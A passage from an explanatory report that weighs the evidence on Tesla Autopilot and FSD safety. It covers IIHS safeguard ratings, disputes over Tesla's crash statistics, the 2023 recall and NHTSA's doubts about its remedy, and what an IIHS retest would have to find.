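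Nobody knew whether the automation was on when any of these cars crashed. The cars were 5 to 11 years old by 2024, and their systems were early designs. Cicchino's conclusion that there is "no convincing evidence" of a safety benefit is fair, but the study is weak evidence either way about Tesla's current software. IIHS does not reject automation in general. Unlike partially automated cars, Waymo's driverless cars don't depend on an attentive driver to catch their mistakes, and in July 2026 IIHS reported that they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (GHSA, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often*, 2026).

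### Tesla's case that FSD is safer

Tesla has much better data than Cicchino had. It knows when FSD was on, and its figures cover recent software. For Tesla, a major collision is essentially one that sets off an airbag or a similar single-use safety device. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) and Teslarati reported these figures:

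| Driving | Major collisions | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 16,131 | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 855,000 |
| US average | nearly 5 million | 660,000 |

On these numbers, a Tesla on FSD goes eight times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions.

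Tesla puts more weight on the comparison with its own manually driven cars, which it calls the most direct because the same equipment records both kinds of driving. The advantage in that comparison is about 2.4 times. It remains when Tesla separates the roads by type, which answers the common objection that people use automation mainly on easy highways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, covers nearly two billion FSD miles in 2025. Compared with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features, it reports major collision rates 69% lower on arterial roads, 50% lower on urban collector roads and 40% lower on local streets. Automatic emergency braking also activated 74–84% less often.

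The dossier also disputes the concern about attention. FSD drivers had a third as many fatigue events on highways as manual drivers, and a driver-monitoring warning preceded only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes. The low warning rate is less reassuring in light of the Autopilot study, because drivers who have learned when warnings come can avoid them without paying more attention.

### What critics dispute

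The strongest criticism concerns Tesla's comparison with the US average. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags deployed with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of them less severe. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan used only airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's claim of "10 times safer" fell to about three times, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*. Even that figure compares Teslas averaging 4.1 years old with a national fleet averaging 12.8, and newer cars of any make tend to have better safety equipment.

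Two more problems affect the count of FSD crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to react to an unexpected danger. If a driver takes over from FSD and crashes ten seconds later, the crash would count as manual driving, which makes FSD look better and manual driving look worse. He also notes that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. These lost reports should affect the count of manual crashes too, so they matter less for the comparison within Tesla's fleet.

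Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these objections in a letter to NHTSA dated June 16, 2026. They asked whether the agency has evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them, and why it lets Tesla redact details of its crash reports (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also want carmakers to report miles driven, road type and crash severity. NHTSA does not require mileage, so it can't calculate a crash rate from its own reports. The agency said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not comment, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

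Most of these objections do not undermine the comparison between Teslas on FSD and Teslas driven manually. Its main weakness is that drivers choose when to use FSD. They may take over in heavy rain, confusing traffic or low sun, and the harder miles would then count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that its fleet-wide figures do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that they are not causal estimates. People who pay for FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners.

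Cicchino's Nissan result shows how misleading such differences can be. Tesla could run a similar check by comparing FSD users with other Tesla owners when both groups are driving manually on the same kinds of road. If the FSD users still crash less, part of FSD's apparent benefit comes from the drivers rather than the software.

Even a real reduction in the crash rate would not show that Tesla's safeguards are adequate. The crash rate on FSD depends on both the software and the people supervising it, some of whom prevented crashes by taking over in time.

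## How Tesla's later updates have been assessed

IIHS does not appear to have retested either Tesla system. Harkey said in March 2024 that the institute would test the software Tesla had revised for the recall, but in January 2026 the IIHS ratings page still listed only version 2023.7.10 for both systems. Its home page featured no new safeguard rating in early December 2026. That is weak evidence, because a home page shows only a few items, but there is no other sign of a retest. Information about the later software comes from other testers, NHTSA and Tesla.

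### Awards for other things

Tesla has done well in other IIHS tests, and buyers could easily mistake those results for ratings of its safeguards. In September 2026 the 2026–27 Model Y earned a Top Safety Pick+, the institute's highest award. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the criteria as three crash tests, headlights, and how well the car avoids hitting pedestrians and other vehicles. The Model Y was good in all of them. Safeguards for partial automation don't count toward the award. The Model 3, whose safeguards IIHS rated poor, earned the lower-tier Top Safety Pick in December 2025 (IIHS, 2025). Since poor safeguards don't keep a car from winning an award, a carmaker has less reason to fix them than to fix a bad crash test result.

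The Model Y was also the first vehicle to pass NHTSA's new tests of driver-assistance systems, according to Reuters' *Tesla Model Y is first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance system*. The tests cover automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping assistance, and blind spot warning and intervention. Reuters does not list a test of driver monitoring.

### What the 2023 recall changed

Recall 23V-838 resulted from an investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to Krisher's *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* (2024). Foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*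 (2024).

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla described the defect as controls that, in certain circumstances, "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" of Autosteer. Tesla added that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

The recall remedy was a free software download, starting with version 2023.44.30 in December 2023. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* says that cars with a cabin camera and a newer Autopilot computer (Hardware 3.0 or 4.0) would get the update first. Cars with older computers, and those with Hardware 3.0 but no cabin camera, would get it later. The recall covers Model S cars from as early as 2012. In cars without a cabin camera, the software can check the driver's hands but not their eyes.

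NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or about 99%, had the update by the end of 2025. About 90% had it by the end of March 2024, the month IIHS published ratings of the older software.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, divides the remedy into five parts. The last column below is an inference from the IIHS protocol because IIHS has not scored the update.

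| Problem | Tesla's change | Likely effect on Autopilot's IIHS score |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers unsure whether Autosteer is on | Optional setting that starts Autosteer with a single pull of the stalk and cancels cruise control along with it if the driver steers | None, because lane centering still switches off |
| Use away from highways | Stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic controls | None, because IIHS does not test at intersections |
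| Drivers disengaging as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Possibly better driver monitoring |
| Drivers disengaging later on | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | None, because IIHS gives no credit for suspensions |
| Small, low alerts | Larger text, higher on the center screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) | None, because IIHS counts kinds of alert and their timing |

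The suspension may be more useful than the IIHS scoring suggests. Drivers in the Autopilot study learned to answer each alert just before it escalated, so a penalty for ignoring a single alert would rarely have affected them. Under the new rules, frequent warnings for inattention can also count toward a suspension. This is close to Mueller and colleagues' idea of a car that gets stricter with drivers who keep triggering alerts. Whether it works depends on how many warnings Tesla tolerates, and NHTSA noted that other factors may also have to be present before a driver gets a strike.

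The change to steering goes against IIHS's advice. In the older design, a driver who turned the wheel firmly enough cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control running, and might not notice that the car had stopped steering. Tesla's option cancels both, so the car slows down noticeably. IIHS recommends that lane centering stay on while the driver steers, which would avoid this confusion.

### Tests of the updated cars

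Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, tried the update within days of its release. Fortune (2023) reported that Kelly Funkhouser, who works on vehicle technology there, could still use Autopilot in an updated Model S on roads that weren't controlled-access highways. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but the recall only added checks on other roads and didn't block Autosteer on them. Funkhouser said the rest of the recall was hard to test because Tesla had been vague about what it was changing.

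A fuller test by Consumer Reports found that Autopilot kept working on all types of road with the cabin camera completely covered, and did not warn the driver about the blocked camera. When the tester also rested one hand on the wheel, the car gave no warnings to pay attention. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Updated Autopilot Still Not Safe Enough, Consumer Reports Says* quotes Funkhouser's conclusion that a driver could be asleep and get no warning as long as they were holding the wheel. Consumer Reports also complained that the larger alerts draw the driver's eyes from the road to the center screen, and found the strikes policy too unreliable to encourage safer driving.

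The journalist Geoffrey Fowler got a slightly different result when he covered the lens with a smiley-face sticker. Autosteer still started, but the car gave more warnings to keep hands on the wheel, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023). Both results make sense if the software relies on the steering-wheel sensor when the camera is blocked. The car would then warn drivers more often, but only if they weren't holding the wheel.

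Relying on the wheel would not satisfy IIHS, which gives no credit for monitoring the eyes or head if the car ignores a covered camera. If Autopilot still behaves as Consumer Reports described, it could get at most a marginal grade for driver monitoring, and only if the steering-wheel sensor also passes the IIHS deception test. However, neither Fowler nor Consumer Reports followed the IIHS protocol, and Tesla has had almost three years since then to change the software.

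In its own preliminary test, NHTSA's research center compared cars before and after the update and found no difference in when the warnings began with the camera obscured. The Associated Press reported no difference in the warnings generally, which goes further than NHTSA did. The update may well have made warnings start earlier for drivers whose camera had a clear view. NHTSA's result still matters because covering the camera is the obvious way around a stricter system.

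### NHTSA's doubts about the remedy

On April 25, 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy was adequate. Besides the camera test, it was concerned about 20 crashes of cars that already had the update:

- In nine, the car struck a vehicle, object or person in its path.
- Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road.
- In five, the driver had cancelled Autosteer inadvertently by steering, and cruise control had stayed on.

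Twenty crashes among roughly 1.8 million updated cars do not show that the remedy failed, because even a very good remedy would leave some crashes, and without mileage no one can tell whether the crash rate fell. NHTSA evidently recognized this, since it asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without the update, and for counts of hands-on-wheel warnings. With those figures it could compare crash rates and see whether drivers were getting more warnings.

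The five steering crashes look worse for Tesla because the recall included a fix for that problem. In cars that received the update by download, the single-pull setting is off until the owner turns it on in a menu. Drivers can turn it off again just as easily, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. The agency asked how many cars had the setting on and why it wasn't the default. The agency did not report whether any of the five drivers had turned it on.

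NHTSA also questioned whether the remedy would last. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after activation. It had also released separate updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and collisions in high-speed turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why those weren't part of the recall. Koopman told Krisher that Tesla had made the smallest fix it thought NHTSA might accept. The letter doesn't establish that, but a safety fix that most owners may never have switched on is hard to defend.

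It is unclear whether the query was still open in late 2026 or how Tesla responded. NHTSA limited the query to Tesla's Level 2 features other than "Full-Self Driving Supervised/Beta", so a finding that the remedy was adequate would not cover FSD, which now does most of the driving.

### FSD's shift from hands to eyes

Tesla began using the cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021. According to InsideEVs' *CR*, Consumer Reports found at the time that drivers could still use a phone with Autopilot on, and that both Autopilot and FSD Beta worked with the camera's view blocked. FSD Beta still earned no credit for driver monitoring when IIHS tested it two years later.

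By late 2025, driver monitoring had shifted its focus to the driver's eyes. FSD no longer required hands on the wheel, while Autopilot did (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). Tesla's public position is less clear. In September 2026, Reuters still reported that, according to the company, both systems need a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, although many owners say they can take their hands off for long periods.

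Eye tracking could help FSD's rating. A car that reliably monitors the driver's eyes and head but not the hands can get an acceptable grade for driver monitoring, which carries 5 demerits compared with the 30 FSD Beta received. The car would also have to respond properly to a covered camera, and there is no published test of whether current FSD versions do. Eye tracking would require more of the driver than an occasional nudge of the wheel. But Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Krisher that people can keep their eyes on the road with their mind "a million miles away", and that no monitoring technology will force them to pay attention.

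Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants the monitoring relaxed. At the annual shareholder meeting in November 2025, he said the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and that within a month or two, after looking closely at the safety statistics, Tesla would let people text and drive. His reason was that people really want to do this. On December 4, an X user asked whether drivers could text with FSD version 14.2.1, and Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

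Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. Rogelberg found that Tesla's Model Y manual told drivers not to use handheld devices while using Autopilot features. If the camera detects one while Autopilot is on, the touchscreen displays a reminder to pay attention.

Mueller objected that partial automation is designed around a driver who stays involved. If drivers are allowed to text, she said, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". This is a good answer to Musk's appeal to statistics, because Tesla's crash figures come from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road and can't show how FSD would do with drivers who are reading their phones. Tesla would need evidence on how often FSD makes a dangerous mistake that a texting driver would miss.

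Letting drivers text would also worsen FSD's score in a retest. If FSD let the driver in the reminder test look down for more than 15 seconds without giving two kinds of alert, its grade for reminders would fall from acceptable to poor. If its other 2023 grades stayed the same, its total would rise from 110 demerits to 135, above Autopilot's 130.

Tesla still required FSD users to watch the road as of November 2026, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Tesla had added "Supervised" to FSD's name after California regulators accused it of misleading customers. It is not clear from Tesla's public statements how long a driver can look away before current versions react. It is also unclear whether Tesla still sells the simpler system as Autopilot, although news reports continue to use the name.

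### Pressure for a federal test

In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, urged the government to act on misuse of both systems. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that his letter cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. The videos can't show how common the problem is, and some may be staged. But if even a few are genuine, drivers have been able to sleep with the automation running, which monitoring is meant to prevent.

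Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when the camera was obstructed, visibility was poor, or drivers wore sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection. NHTSA had evaluated Autopilot with a blocked camera in 2024, but it has not published a comparable test of FSD.

NHTSA has two investigations of FSD, but they are mainly about how the car drives. One, which it escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether FSD detects problems and warns drivers in poor visibility. The other, from October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Osmonbekov notes that the second will also examine whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond when FSD did something unexpected. That bears on supervision in a way the IIHS tests don't, because even an attentive driver can fail to prevent a crash if the car runs a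 red light with no warning.

### What a retest would have to find

Harkey said in 2024 that carmakers could raise their ratings by adopting existing technology for functions such as driver monitoring and attention warnings, according to Carrier Management, but that would not be enough for Tesla. The table below is calculated from the IIHS demerits and does not show test results. It starts from the 2023 grades and improves them step by step, leaving the other categories unchanged.

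| Hypothetical result | Autopilot | FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Good monitoring and reminders | 70 (poor) | 75 (poor) |
| The same, and four of six safety-feature checks passed | 50 (poor) | 55 (poor) |
| The same, and five of six passed | 30 (marginal) | 35 (marginal) |
| The same, and all six passed | 20 (acceptable) | 25 (acceptable) |

Even perfect monitoring and reminders would leave both systems rated poor. To do better, Tesla would also have to pass at least five of the six checks on seat belts, automatic emergency braking and the lane departure feature. Neither system could earn a good rating without a better grade for cooperative steering, because a poor grade there adds 10 demerits and a good rating allows at most 9.

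Failing to respond to a blocked camera would also limit Tesla's overall ratings. A car that passed everything else in the last row would still earn only a marginal grade for monitoring hands. Autopilot would then total 35 and FSD 40, both marginal.

The published tests of updated Teslas cover almost only monitoring and warnings. Nobody seems to have repeated the six safety-feature checks, which account for 50 of the demerits, and Tesla did not mention seat belts or AEB in its description of the recall remedy. The Model Y's good crash-prevention ratings show that its AEB works, but not whether a driver can use the automation with AEB switched off, which is what the safeguard test checks.
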